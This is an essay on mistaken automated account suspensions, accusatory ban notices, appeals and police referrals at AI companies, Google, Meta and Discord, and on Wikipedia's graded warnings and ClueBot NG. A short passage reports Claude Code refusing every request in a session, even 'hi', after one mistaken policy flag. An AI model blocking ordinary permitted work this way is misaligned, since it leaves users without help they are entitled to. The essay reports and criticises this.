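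At first jungwuk suspected a chat moderation bot, whose instructions told it to delete sexual content about children. A few days later jungwuk suspected a translation tool on a Minecraft server, which might have passed on a stranger's message. OpenAI didn't say which message it had flagged, so even an innocent person could only guess, and would probably guess more than once. This made jungwuk's defence look worse whether or not it was true, because a reviewer could easily take the changing explanation as a sign of guilt.

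Appeals seem to offer little chance to correct a wrong guess. The recruiter received a form reply ending, "We will no longer consider additional requests to appeal this case." In *Caught in a False-Positive Wave?*, Vetalsmirnov described a rejection within seconds. If that is accurate, no person read the appeal, though somebody may have read the flagged conversations earlier. In both cases, a staff member followed up after the user posted publicly.

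On 5 June 2026, OpenAI reported that "an issue caused some user accounts to be incorrectly suspended", and it restored them in under three hours, according to Pulsetic's *ChatGPT Status · History · Incident #4326* (2026). The company did not disclose the number of accounts or the cause, which may have been a software fault rather than a series of wrong flags. But *OpenAI Admits Bug Behind Incorrect Account Suspensions and Begins Restoring Affected Users* mentions customers whose appeals OpenAI's automated system rejected almost immediately. If these customers were among those wrongly suspended, the system upheld suspensions that OpenAI soon afterwards called incorrect.

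Another group of complaints followed in late June. Several people in the thread *Pro 20x Account Deactivated Due to Potential Guardrail False Positives* had lost accounts that they used for security work, and at least two had OpenAI's approval for such work. Others blamed a billing problem or a fault in usage limits. Staff wrote that they were investigating. One user then got an email that began, "We have determined that we incorrectly deactivated your account access." OpenAI did not suggest in the email that the user had done anything to cause the closure. The user also found that their paid subscription was gone.

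### Measures short of closure

Blocking a single reply does much less damage than closing an account, as long as later replies aren't blocked too. In June 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reported that after one mistaken "Usage Policy violation" the program refused everything else in the session, even "hi". *Claude Code keeps blocking you with a "Usage Policy violation"*, a help page made by a user, advises against rewording requests because the block doesn't depend on their vocabulary. By calling the problem a violation, Anthropic led honest programmers to look for an offence in routine code edits. An error message such as "our filter has stopped this session, so please start a new one" might have saved them time.

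A company can also pass a request to a weaker model. The user still gets an answer and reads no accusation, but if nobody tells them about the switch, they may unknowingly rely on worse work and can't correct a mistaken decision. Anthropic's promise in June 2026 to disclose downgrades covered those made over national security concerns. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* interprets the company's terms for developers as guaranteeing no notice and allowing it to block or alter outputs silently.

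OpenAI announced a similar approach to violence on 30 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will be more cautious with information that could be misused when someone's recent chats show warning signs. The company also plans to let it end conversations in which someone fixates on hurting people. For questions about past mass attacks, OpenAI instead limited the detail for everyone, whatever their age or reason for asking. That will frustrate some historians, but it avoids singling out any user as a suspect.

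Asking for identification also avoids an accusation, at least at first, because the company asks only who the user is. But users give up some privacy, and those who can't or won't provide documents may lose their accounts anyway. In Italy, OpenAI gives customers 60 days to prove their age, then disables the account until they do. Professional approval may reduce suspicion of a security researcher, but the complaints in June suggest that it doesn't reliably prevent a closure.

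In November 2026 OpenAI introduced a graduated response for people who appear to be looking for sexual material involving children. ChatGPT shows a warning that explains the consequences and points to specialist help. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI also removes the conversation and pauses the account for 24 hours, and that repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, closure or a report to the authorities. A wrongly flagged person therefore loses access to the account for a day rather than permanently, but removing the conversation could take away the text they would need to show the flag was wrong.

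OpenAI released no error rate for the detector behind these warnings, but results from two companies that tested its new image detector suggest how hard accurate detection is. At fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. At invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban. *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (Technopolis News, 2026) describes how the detector gives a score to guide human reviewers, which is a sensible use for flags of that quality. An automatic warning needs wording that is also true for users a reviewer would have cleared.

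### Acting early and telling the police

The companies have good reasons to act before they are certain of misconduct. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, including scams, cyberattacks and biological misuse. A fraudster who keeps an account during a long exchange of letters can go on finding victims. But in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI concedes that a "meaningful share" of threat activity is ambiguous, because a request to translate a text or modify code could be innocent or part of an attack. A company that acts early on such requests will act against some innocent people.

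The strongest recent argument for acting sooner is the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, Canada, on 10 February 2026. In June 2025, one of OpenAI's detectors had flagged the shooter's account over possible violence. CP24 reported in *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) that staff reviewed the account, closed it and considered telling the police, but decided not to. The plaintiffs' law firm Edelson says in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* that eight people died and that some of the roughly dozen employees who reviewed the account had wanted to call the police.

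OpenAI's rule for referrals at the time required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". The company had also argued that too many referrals could cause distress, for example if officers turned up unannounced at a young person's home, and this is a real harm when the suspicion is false. But OpenAI had judged the evidence strong enough to close the attacker's account and too weak to warn anyone else. After the shooting, it discovered that the attacker had continued to use ChatGPT through a second account.

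In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that the company had already loosened its criteria for reporting accounts with help from mental health, behavioural and police experts. A case could now qualify even if the user had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. OpenAI would have reported the Tumbler Ridge account under the new criteria. The company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of people who return after a ban, and periodic reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems.

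A named target and a date help distinguish a plan from a fantasy, a joke or a novel, so a company that no longer requires them will probably report more harmless people. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to the police in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no baseline for comparison. Nobody outside OpenAI can estimate how many of the reports were right without knowing what the police found.

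One referral with a known outcome concerned a 25-year-old Florida man who had told ChatGPT he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. OpenAI reported him to the FBI. The deputy who read two months of his messages saw rehearsal and planning, and the woman's screenshots of threats he had sent her directly showed that he was also threatening her outside the chat. In August he pleaded guilty to three felonies, including aggravated stalking, and received eight years' probation, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述"杀害前女友"计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), which summarises a USA Today story.

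Anthropic's known reports are harder to judge. In August 2026 it told San Francisco police about a user who claimed to have bought a rifle and named the company's chief executive as a target. The man later said he was joking, and by early September police had not charged him. About six weeks later the company reported a Florida woman who had told Claude she would shoot up a sheriff's office. She said she used Claude as a diary, but prosecutors charged her with a felony. In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, Brinsa (2026) accepts that the company had reason to report both users but objects that it has published no threshold for such reports.

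The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026) counts at least nine police reports that year over threats to Anthropic's staff and offices, five of them about threats made in conversations with Claude. Anthropic identified users to the police even when its security staff doubted the threats. One defence is that police can check things a company can't, but officers then need to hear about the doubt as well as the threat.

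### What secrecy can justify

Companies also have reasons to keep a notice vague. If they tell a fraudster exactly which message exposed the fraud, the fraudster can open another account and reword it. Some reports must stay confidential. If OpenAI had told the man in Florida that it was contacting the FBI, he might have destroyed evidence or acted sooner.

These reasons justify keeping details of the detection method and the investigation secret, but not withholding the whole accusation. A company could tell the teacher, "On 3 May our system flagged an email you pasted as possible phishing." She already knows what she pasted, and the sentence doesn't reveal how the detector recognised it. She could then reply that she had asked whether the email was genuine.

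A notice that identified the flagged message would also show a determined attacker what triggered the detector. But an attacker can already learn this by testing one message per account and seeing which accounts are closed. Withholding the message probably harms honest customers more, because they have one account and aren't running tests. For the riskiest categories, a company could state the rule and an approximate date in the notice, and disclose the exact message only in an appeal that a person handles.

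Secrecy also doesn't explain an appeal rejected within seconds, because a reviewer can read a customer's explanation without revealing anything about the detector. The campaign group No AI Lockout asks for "a real review, a real reason, and a way back", and European law already requires some of this. Review works best if the second reviewer can read the conversation and hasn't seen the first reviewer's conclusion. Otherwise they may repeat the mistake, as Anthropic's team seems to have done with Belo.

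A company can still act early if its first step is temporary. If it suspects a live fraud, it can suspend the account at once, describe the suspension as a precaution and decide on closure after hearing from the customer. Anthropic already does something like this for organisations. When it puts one on hold over "unusual activity", members see the hold when they log in and can click a button to request a review.

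A user who is reported to the police gets no such chance to respond, because officers may arrive before the user knows that anyone has read their messages. The safeguards have to come earlier, in the human review and in what the company passes on. In the Florida case, the police received only the man's side of the conversation, without ChatGPT's replies. His threats were plain enough, but with a novelist or someone playing a game, ChatGPT's replies could show that the threat was fiction.

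OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). The useful figure would be the number of people the police visited and found to be no danger to anyone, since readers could learn little about false accusations from a count of referrals alone.

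## Mistaken bans at Google, Meta and Discord

Most people keep far more of their lives with Google and Meta than with an AI company. Someone who loses a Google account can lose their email, family photographs and the ability to reset passwords on dozens of other websites, and a Facebook account may hold twenty years of contacts. Google, Meta and the chat platform Discord have all admitted closing accounts by mistake. In several cases the police, a journalist or the company itself later established what had happened, which is rare among the complaints about OpenAI and Anthropic.

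### A photograph for the doctor

In February 2021 a father in San Francisco noticed that his toddler's penis was swollen and painful. It was a weekend during the pandemic, so a nurse asked the parents to send photographs before a video consultation. The father's Android phone automatically copied the pictures to Google's servers. The doctor prescribed antibiotics. Two days after the parents took the photographs, Google closed the father's account. Kashmir Hill reported his story in The New York Times in August 2022, giving only his first name, Mark.

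Hash matching could not have flagged these new pictures, so the flag probably came from a classifier. Google's staff check what the classifier flags before the company reports anyone, so a person had probably looked at Mark's photographs and confirmed the flag. Google later told Hill that its reviewers had seen no rash or redness. The reviewers had only the pictures to judge by, though whether such a picture is abuse depends largely on why somebody took it.

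Google told Mark that it had disabled the account over "harmful content" that was "a severe violation of Google's policies and might be illegal". A link led to a list of possible reasons, including child sexual abuse. Google stated the policy violation as fact and hedged only the rest of the accusation, as it did in its notice to Noah Dunnagan four years after Hill's story. Mark guessed the cause at once and explained his son's infection in an appeal. A few days later, Google refused to restore the account and gave no reason.

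Meanwhile, Google had reported Mark, and the San Francisco police obtained a warrant for everything in his account. The investigator concluded that no crime had occurred but couldn't reach Mark, who had lost his email address and phone number because Google provided both. Mark learned of the investigation from a letter in December 2021. He sent Google the police report, but it still did not restore his account. When Hill asked, the company stood by its decision and mentioned a video in the account of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark didn't remember the video but thought it sounded like a private family moment.

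Mark needed a reviewer who could weigh his explanation, ask to see the doctor's messages and later take account of what the police had concluded. A smaller penalty would also have helped. If Google had blocked the photographs but left his email and phone number working, the police could have called him. A notice saying "Our system flagged photographs you uploaded this week as possible child abuse images" would have been more accurate and less insulting, but it would have changed little because Mark already knew which pictures were at issue.

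### Accusations of child exploitation at Meta

Since 2025 many Facebook and Instagram users have lost accounts over the same accusation. CTV News' *Meta accounts being disabled for unclear reasons* describes similar reports from both sides of the Atlantic. According to CTV News' *Albertans among users frustrated over suspended Instagram accounts*, Talon Doak, a DJ and music producer in Calgary, lost his business account for "not meeting our Community Standards on child sexual exploitation and nudity". He appealed straight away, and Meta told him to expect an answer in a day or two. About 130 days later he had heard nothing more.

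Meta named a rule, which Google had not done for Mark. But the rule covers both nudity and exploitation, so a parent who posts a bath-time photograph could get the same notice as somebody who trades abuse images. Doak could not know from the rule's name alone which post Meta objected to or how serious an offence it suspected.

In June 2025 Meta acknowledged that a technical error had sent violation notices to parenting, birdwatching and other Facebook groups, according to SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026). The admission did not cover personal accounts. The same month Meta permanently banned the Instagram account of Madison Archer, an Australian beautician, after she posted a video of herself with her daughter. Meta cited child exploitation and refused her appeal. After ABC News in Australia contacted the company, it restored the account and told her, "We're sorry that we've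 got this wrong".

In another case, the detector may have correctly flagged the content even though the account holder hadn't posted it. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) recounts a New York Times story about Athenia Rodney, who had run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years. She lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had taken them over. If the hackers posted the material, a reviewer who looked only at the posts would have confirmed the violation, and the evidence clearing Rodney would have been in the sign-in records. She sent identity documents, complained to a federal regulator and wrote to Meta's staff on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until the newspaper intervened.

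Camille Hanson and her husband, who teach English online from Portugal, had nearly a million followers when Meta accused them of fraud and deception in March 2026. A week after she appealed, Meta replied, "All your information will be permanently deleted," and added that she could not request another review. A company can still correct a mistaken ban a year later if it has kept the account's data, but it can't restore the followers and posts once it has deleted them.

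Jasmine Ault of Toronto learned even less about what she had supposedly done. On 24 September 2026, Meta closed her 20-year-old Facebook account, an Instagram account from 2011 and another for her dog, according to The Canadian Press' *Canadian says Meta won't let her talk to a human* (2026). Meta told her only that her Facebook account "doesn't follow our rules", according to a CBC report cited by SmarterArticles. Within minutes of her appeal, Meta told her the case was closed and she could not appeal again. She stayed up for about 26 hours trying to resolve the problem. She then paid US$14.99 for Meta Verified, a subscription Meta had advertised as offering direct access to support, but reached another chatbot. It closed her ticket because she had "reached her limit of support interactions".

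Meta has not said publicly which rule it thinks Ault broke, so nobody outside the company knows whether the closure was a mistake. She suspects a hacker, because she found suspicious login attempts from shortly before the closure and Meta's records linked her phone number to somebody in India. If she is right, Meta could have helped her a great deal by writing in its notice, "Someone signed in from a new device and posted material that our system flagged. Was this you?" She could have answered in a minute. But her answer would have been useful only if somebody read it, and an appeal that closes within minutes leaves little time for that.

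Archer and Rodney got their accounts back after reporters called, and so did a business owner in Perth, according to *I Felt Defamed*. Reporters choose sympathetic cases, so we can't infer from these how often Meta makes mistakes. But Meta reversed itself quickly once someone outside the company asked, which suggests that its appeals process is poor at finding mistakes.

Meta is nevertheless relying more on software. In March 2026 it announced that AI would take over more of the decisions about which accounts break its rules, as well as the appeals, and months later it laid off staff who had done that work. A spokesman told The New York Times that the new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. He added that Meta's older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about.

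The improvement is smaller than those percentages suggest. Suppose that staff close 100 accounts, 10 of them wrongly. If "mistakes" means wrongful closures, the new tools would close 99 accounts correctly and about 9 wrongly, which raises the share of closures that are correct from 90% to 92%. Many innocent people would still need a working appeal, and if the appeal process misses the error, it makes little difference to them whether older or newer software closed their account.

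### What the Oversight Board found

In June 2026 the Oversight Board, a group of outside experts that Meta funds to review some of its decisions, ruled on a permanent account ban for the first time. *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* concerned an Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers who had twice posted a journalist's face with a bullseye over it. The Board agreed with the ban. Meta had already restricted the account ten times without changing the user's behaviour, and the Board considered the threats credible.

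It was much less happy with how Meta closes accounts in general. Meta permanently closes an account when the user's strikes for violations reach a threshold, but it can also do so after a single violation that it considers egregious, such as posting child exploitation material. One false positive in an egregious category can therefore permanently close someone's account, whereas one under the strike system might only lead to a warning.

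The Oversight Board found that users would struggle to work out which route applied to them. Meta spreads the explanation over several pages, some of which contradict each other. One lists a 30-day restriction after five strikes, and another lists it after ten. The Board also found that Instagram has hardly any penalties short of closing an account. The main one is to stop the user from broadcasting live, which only people with more than 1,000 followers can do. The Board proposed making accounts read-only for a while or, for some egregious violations with mitigating factors, suspending them for a long but limited time.

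The Board received more than 750 public comments that met its terms. Most came from users who did not understand why Meta had closed their accounts or thought the reason was wrong, and many had been accused of posting child exploitation content. People who have lost an account have a clear motive to comment, and the Board had no authority to hear their cases as appeals. Commenters also reported that Meta denied appeals within moments, but the Board describes these reports as anecdotal. Still, the complaints are hard to dismiss because they closely resemble cases reported in the press.

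In response, the Board set out principles for Meta and other platforms. A company should promptly tell users which rule they broke, what the penalty is, how to appeal and what part automation played, and users should still be able to see this information after losing their account. Users should also be able to give written reasons for an appeal, perhaps using ready-made labels such as "it's satire". The Board says an appeal isn't effective if the company just runs the decision through the same automated process again. It wants companies to prioritise human review in borderline cases, especially where one violation is enough to close an account.

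These principles would have helped Ault more than Doak, because Meta had already told Doak which rule it thought he had broken. The Board does not require notices to include the flagged post or the detector's confidence. It also assumes the accusation is correct when it calls for notice of the rule that users "violated". It asks platforms to publish how many accounts they close under each one-violation rule, but not how many of those closures were wrong.

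Because the case was a pilot, the Board made no formal recommendations. Meta welcomed the decision, pointed out that the Board had upheld the closure, and promised to review the Board's suggestions, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process*. Board member Michael McConnell called the closures "not only inexplicable: unexplained", as quoted in Poynter's *A hyperlocal news page falls victim to Facebook's AI* (2026). Meta said it would respond within two months.

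In December 2026 the Oversight Board took up an account closure that began with user reports instead of automated detection. *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (Oversight Board, 2026) describes an Instagram account with a racial slur in its name and a profile picture of Romanian fascist leaders. After two users reported the account, a human reviewer judged that the picture broke Meta's rules, and Meta closed the account, which had no other posts. Meta said it would have removed the same image from an ordinary post, but that as a profile picture it signalled support for a hate organisation.

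That infers a person's purpose from their content. The slur in the name makes the inference plausible here, but Meta also told the Board that it sometimes closes accounts because of a single profile element. A history teacher might use a period photograph without endorsing anyone in it, so a notice in such a case should identify the picture without making claims about the user's beliefs. The user in the Romanian case did not appeal.

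### A bug at Discord

Some Discord users lost their accounts even though human review worked. In July 2026 the company disclosed that a bug had wrongly banned about 8,200 users since May, plus 200 more in a single weekend.

Discord checks images for similarity to known harmful material. This can catch altered copies of a harmful image, but it can also flag innocent images that look similar. The AI Incident Database includes a report by The Verge that people had lost accounts for posting grids and other "benign" images. Some had posted Minecraft inventories, according to Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug*. These inventories show small items in rows of squares, so the software probably rates one as very similar to another.

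Because Discord knows that similarity matching produces false positives, its system was meant to pause a user's uploads while an employee looked at the image. The bug banned the user instead. It also stopped the system from lifting the ban, which "just stayed in place" after staff had "reviewed and cleared those accounts", according to the company's explanation in GMX. Windows Central found it hard to imagine anybody looking at a Minecraft inventory and deciding on a ban, and by Discord's account no employee made that decision.

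The planned pause was a good response to a weak flag, and Discord could have described it honestly: "We've paused your uploads while a person checks a picture you posted." No wording could have made the ban fair, but a notice like that might have exposed the bug sooner, because users who found their whole account gone could have reported that it didn't match the notice. Users who are told they were banned for harmful content can only insist they are innocent, as guilty users also do.

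The company took about two months to find the fault, and did so only after a wave of public complaints. It could have found the fault without them by comparing, once a day, the users its staff had cleared with the users the system had banned. Its own records must have shown thousands of people in both groups.

Discord had made a similar mistake in an earlier wave of bans. An announcement on the server of the game Marvel Rivals apparently triggered Discord's child safety filters, and users were accused of breaking child safety rules. Discord restored the accounts and offered three months of its paid subscription, Nitro, according to TechIssuesToday's *Discord apologizes for mass bans, offers Nitro as compensation*. Some recipients thought Discord's emails were fake, and an employee had to confirm on Reddit that they were real. Free months make up for some of the inconvenience, but a person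 whom a company has linked to child abuse probably also wants a plain written withdrawal of the accusation to show anyone who heard about the ban.

### A suspected bot at Google

Dunnagan was trying to use Antigravity, Google's coding app, which required an identity check before he could use its models. Sharma reports that Google disabled his account while he was trying to complete the check. Google's notice to him on 28 November 2026 suggested that a bot had made the account. Many developers concluded that they could lose their email by using Google's AI.

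Google denied any connection with AI use. It also said that when people misuse Antigravity or the Gemini models, it normally warns them first and then disables only that service. This is a proportionate penalty, and it limits the damage when a flag is wrong. But it would not have helped Dunnagan, because Google didn't suspect him of misusing AI. Google can still impose the most damaging penalty, disabling the whole account, when it suspects a bot or a hijacking, and in those cases the owner may well be the victim.

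A penalty on one service can also affect others. During the same weekend another developer, Ed Andersen, wrote that he had tried to buy fried chicken with his Android phone and that Google had frozen his payments account. The freeze stopped his advertising income and removed his YouTube channel from the programme that pays creators. Andersen did not say that he had lost his whole Google account.

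Better wording could have improved Dunnagan's case more than any of the others. Google had seen signals that might have meant a hijacking, a bot or something else. It could have written, "We've locked this account because of unusual activity. Please confirm that it's yours." That message would be true for an innocent owner, a hijacking victim or a person running bots, and an innocent owner could easily do what it asks. Google now says it is "significantly expanding" verification by text message in such situations, so that more people can unlock their accounts themselves. Text verification would not have helped Mark in San Francisco, who lost his phone number along with his account and had never denied that the account was his.

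### What a false accusation does to people

In a 2021 paper, the mental health researchers Samantha Brooks and Neil Greenberg reviewed 20 studies of people wrongfully accused of crimes. The accused described anxiety, depression and other illness, a loss of identity, and stigma that could outlast exoneration. Families suffered too, through strained relationships and suspicion from neighbours. Many people lost jobs or savings, and many came to distrust the justice system. Much of this evidence comes from small interview studies, and people badly harmed by an accusation are probably more willing to give interviews.

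Many of the people in those studies had also gone to prison, so the findings don't fully apply to someone who gets an email from Meta. An account notice involves no arrest, trial or imprisonment. It is also usually private, and stigma requires other people to know. A 2016 Oxford study offers a closer comparison. Carolyn Hoyle and colleagues interviewed teachers, carers and others who had been falsely accused of abuse at work. Some never faced a trial but still reported lasting distress and damage to their careers. However, their employers and colleagues usually knew about the accusation.

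The financial harm carries over most directly. Jennifer Gaskell, who runs a travel agency in Ontario, found many of her clients through Instagram before Meta suspended her account over "inappropriate" material, according to CP24's *Ontario Instagram users frustrated after they say their accounts were wrongfully suspended* (2026). Ault, who works in marketing, can no longer show her portfolio to potential clients. To keep her business going, the business owner in Perth spent $200 she could not afford on text messages. She thought she would have to find a new career and take her son out of his school.

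Closing an account can also isolate people in a way that a private accusation by an employer would not. The Canadian Press reports that Ault had no way to tell her contacts that she hadn't blocked them. She couldn't post an explanation on the service where most of them would look for her. Many people who commented to the Oversight Board described harm to their social lives, mental health and finances.

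The harm caused by the accusation is hard to separate from the harm of losing the account. Ault's notice accused her of almost nothing, and she was still distraught over twenty years of lost memories. A study could separate the two by comparing people who lost similar accounts but received different notices. Without such a study, it seems reasonable to expect the wording to matter most in accusations of child exploitation or fraud, which can end a career if an employer finds out. It probably matters less when the notice concerns a suspected bot.

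The findings from criminal cases apply most fully when the company also reports the user to the police, as Google did with Mark. Police read his private messages and search history, and a less careful investigator might have contacted his employer or tried to have his son removed from his care. An acquittal at least gives a wrongly accused defendant a public answer. Although the police cleared Mark, Google did not change its position.

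### The case for acting anyway

Real abuse on these platforms is also common. Meta said it had removed nearly 135,000 Instagram accounts that left sexualised comments on, or requested sexual images from, accounts run by adults that featured children under 13. It also removed 500,000 accounts linked to them, according to leaderspirit.news. Removing linked accounts makes it harder for an offender to continue under another name, but it also means that one mistaken flag can close several accounts, almost five on average by these figures. This might explain why innocuous accounts, such as the one for Ault's dog, disappear along with their owners' main ones.

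American companies must also report apparent child abuse material they know about, and they risk heavy fines if they knowingly fail to. They face no similar penalty for reporting an innocent parent, so a cautious company will report doubtful cases. This helps explain why Google reported Mark, but not why it kept his account closed after the police had finished investigating, since the law doesn't require a permanent ban.

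Appeals carry a risk, because a support system that readily accepts claims of ownership will also accept some from thieves. In May 2026 hackers used Meta's customer service chatbot against 34,000 Instagram accounts, as Constantin notes. Demanding more evidence before removing threats could also cause harm. The journalist with the bullseye over her face was in danger because Meta acted too slowly, and a stricter standard might have made her wait even longer.

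In January 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, wrote that the company had removed millions of items a day in December 2024 and that one or two in every ten of these removals may have been mistakes. He announced that Meta would require much higher confidence before its systems removed anything. For less serious violations, it would mostly wait for a user to report the content before acting.

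By May 2025, Meta had reported that mistakes in the United States fell by about half between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. Part of that drop may reflect fewer removals, since a company that takes down half as many posts will make half as many mistakes if its decisions are equally reliable. Meta later published a precision of around 90%, which suggests that its decisions did become somewhat more reliable, if Kaplan's estimate measured the same thing.

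Between the same two quarters, bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%, and violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Meta attributed the first increase to a spike in March and the second partly to its efforts to avoid mistakes. An increase of one to three views in every 10,000 is a modest drawback compared with the benefit of halving the number of wrongful removals, although the people whom bullies target may have seen a much larger increase than the average.

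The change did little for people accused of the most serious violations, such as Archer, who lost her account five months later. Meta kept searching automatically for terrorism, child exploitation, drugs and fraud, because missing a real case can be catastrophic. Raising the threshold for flagging child exploitation would be hard to defend, but Meta could make mistaken flags easier to undo by deleting nothing until a person has read the account owner's reply.

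## Wikipedia's graded warnings

Anyone can edit most Wikipedia articles, so volunteers and bots revert bad edits, restoring the earlier text. They usually also leave a warning on the user's talk page, a public page where editors write to each other. These warnings have four levels, and most people start at the mildest, whereas on Meta's platforms a single flag for an egregious violation can close an account.

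### The four levels

Wikipedia's *WikiProject User warnings/Help:Everything* sets out what each level assumes about the user and how stern it should be:

| Level | Assumption about the user | Description of the wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not malicious | "polite pointer to sandbox" |
| 2 | None either way | "polite request to stop" |
| 3 | Bad faith | "stern cease and desist" |
| 4 | Bad faith | "last warning" |

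*Defense Mechanism or Socialization Tactic?* (Geiger, Halfaker and colleagues, 2012) quotes a common first-level warning, which told users that an edit "has been reverted, as it appears to be unconstructive". This is a hedged statement about the edit. By level 3, the sender assumes that the user meant harm, which is the strongest of the four claims a notice can make.

Many volunteers patrol with Huggle, a program that reverts an edit and posts a warning in one step. If it reverts the same person again soon afterwards, its warnings become sterner each time and finally threaten a block, as Faulkner, Walling and Pinchuk (2012) explain in *Etiquette in Wikipedia*. Such tools generally need four warnings in a month before they request a block from administrators, according to *Deny automated recognition* by the Wikipedia editor Yaris678. Volunteers can also skip levels. Wikipedia's *WikiProject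 User warnings/Help:Introduction* recommends level 1 for someone who adds "Hi Joe!" to a page, but a single final warning for someone who vandalises rapidly and repeatedly.

Graded warnings make sense if users read them. A newcomer's first bad edit may be an experiment, but someone who carries on after reading a request to stop probably knows better. Geiger and colleagues tracked 4,512 users who had received a first-level warning, and only 2,451 (54%) opened their talk page within a month. Many of the others had probably left for good, but anyone who kept editing without opening the page could reach level 3, and be accused of bad faith, without having seen the earlier warnings.

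Some people also inherit warnings given to others, because Wikipedia identifies users without an account by their internet address, which everyone in a library or office may share. In the winter of 2011–12, editors tried regularly archiving old warnings on shared addresses, according to Wikipedia's *WikiProject User warnings/Testing*.

### ClueBot NG

Many of the warnings come from ClueBot NG, a bot that reverts suspected vandalism within seconds, before any person has looked at it. According to Yaris678, it makes about 40 reverts an hour and sends about as many messages to users. Its neural network scores each edit between 0 and 1, based on the words added and other statistics. The network learned from edits that volunteers had sorted into vandalism and constructive work.

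The bot's operators choose a maximum false positive rate, and software then finds the threshold that catches the most vandalism without exceeding that rate. According to Wikipedia's *User:ClueBot NG*, the bot catches about 40% of vandalism at a rate of 0.1%, and it caught about 55% at the operators' earlier setting of 0.25%. Older bots, which relied on lists of banned words and similar rules, caught only 5% to 10%.

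The operators have to decide how many honest editors they will wrongly accuse before they learn how much vandalism this will stop. For 100,000 edits, of which 10% are vandalism, the two settings give these results:

| | Rate of 0.25% | Rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Vandalism reverted | 5,500 | 4,000 |
| Constructive edits reverted | 225 | 90 |
| Share of reverts that are wrong | 3.9% | 2.2% |

The stricter setting lets through about 11 more acts of vandalism for every constructive edit it spares. That seems a reasonable trade-off on Wikipedia, where a volunteer can undo most vandalism with a click.

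The 10% comes from an editor called Stepheng3, who objected to the higher rate during the bot's trial in November 2010 (Wikipedia, *Bots/Requests for approval/ClueBot NG/Trial 2*, 2010). Stepheng3 estimated that 1 revert in 28 was wrong and pointed out that most of the people affected had made fewer than ten edits. Stepheng3 argued that a mistake wouldn't bother an experienced editor, but that a newcomer whose first contribution was removed after three seconds was unlikely to come back. Christopher Breneman, who wrote the detection software, replied that nobody had shown that these people left, and that the bot freed volunteers to write articles.

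Breneman eventually raised the threshold until the bot made no mistakes on the 963 constructive edits in its test set. He estimated the new false-positive rate at about 0.1%, but the test was too small to establish that. A detector with a true rate of 0.3% would still have about a 5% chance of making no errors on 963 edits. The operators later used a random sample of edits, and at least two people reviewed each one.

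Several filters reduce the errors further. The bot doesn't revert users who are on a whitelist or who have many edits and few warnings. It also normally won't revert the same person on the same page twice in a day, so someone it has wrongly reverted can make the edit again. This is a better remedy than any appeal at Meta or OpenAI, because it works at once and the user doesn't have to convince anyone. But the filters mostly protect established editors, so most of the remaining mistakes affect newcomers.

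The bot's notices link to a page for reporting mistakes, and the first notice a user gets also explains how to undo the revert. The advice on the bot's page is to redo the edit, remove the warning and, if the user wishes, report the error. It adds that a wrong revert "does not mean that your edit is bad".

The bot's later warnings are less helpful than its first, so a user it wrongly flags twice gets less help the second time. One user in the 2010 trial complained that "All the text was harsh", though they thought the harsh wording was right for real vandals. They had not realised that they were allowed to undo the revert, and they found the reporting procedure daunting and didn't bother with it. Breneman answered that the first warning was "much nicer" and clearer about mistakes. The developers wanted later warnings to explain that the bot would not revert an edit twice, but had not found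 a way to do so without telling vandals too.

### Tests of friendlier warnings

For a large share of Wikipedia's newcomers, the first contact with the community was a templated warning. In July 2011 researchers told The Signpost (2011), Wikipedia's community newspaper, that almost 75% of newcomers got their first message from a bot or a tool such as Huggle. Geiger and colleagues later put the figure at 80% or more. Faulkner and colleagues counted about 20,000 first warnings a month to new accounts, when roughly 30,000 new accounts a month made at least one edit.

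Halfaker and colleagues (2013) name Wikipedia's strict quality control and the tools that reject contributions as key causes of the fall in the number of newcomers who stay. This is good evidence that automated rejection drives people away, but weaker evidence about the effect of the wording, because a newcomer who loses an hour's work may leave however kind the message is. Separating the two effects requires an experiment in which everyone loses their edit and only the message differs.

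Geiger and colleagues ran one for about two weeks in the autumn of 2011. They altered the first-level vandalism template so that it randomly produced one of three messages:

- The standard message was impersonal and gave instructions, such as to practise in the sandbox and read an introduction to editing.
- A personal message gave the same instructions, but the sender gave their username, took responsibility for the revert and invited questions.
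- Another personal message dropped the instructions and added, "Wikipedia is written by people like you and me."

The analysis covered only people who had opened their talk page, most of whom had no account. It mainly followed what they did over the next 72 hours.

The personal message without instructions clearly led more people to contact the sender. The published coefficients imply that it produced about 28 more contacts per 100 registered users than the standard message did, but only about one more per 100 users without an account. It also seems to have kept some people editing. For registered users who had never received a message before, the coefficients imply that it nearly doubled the odds of continuing, although this is a rough estimate.

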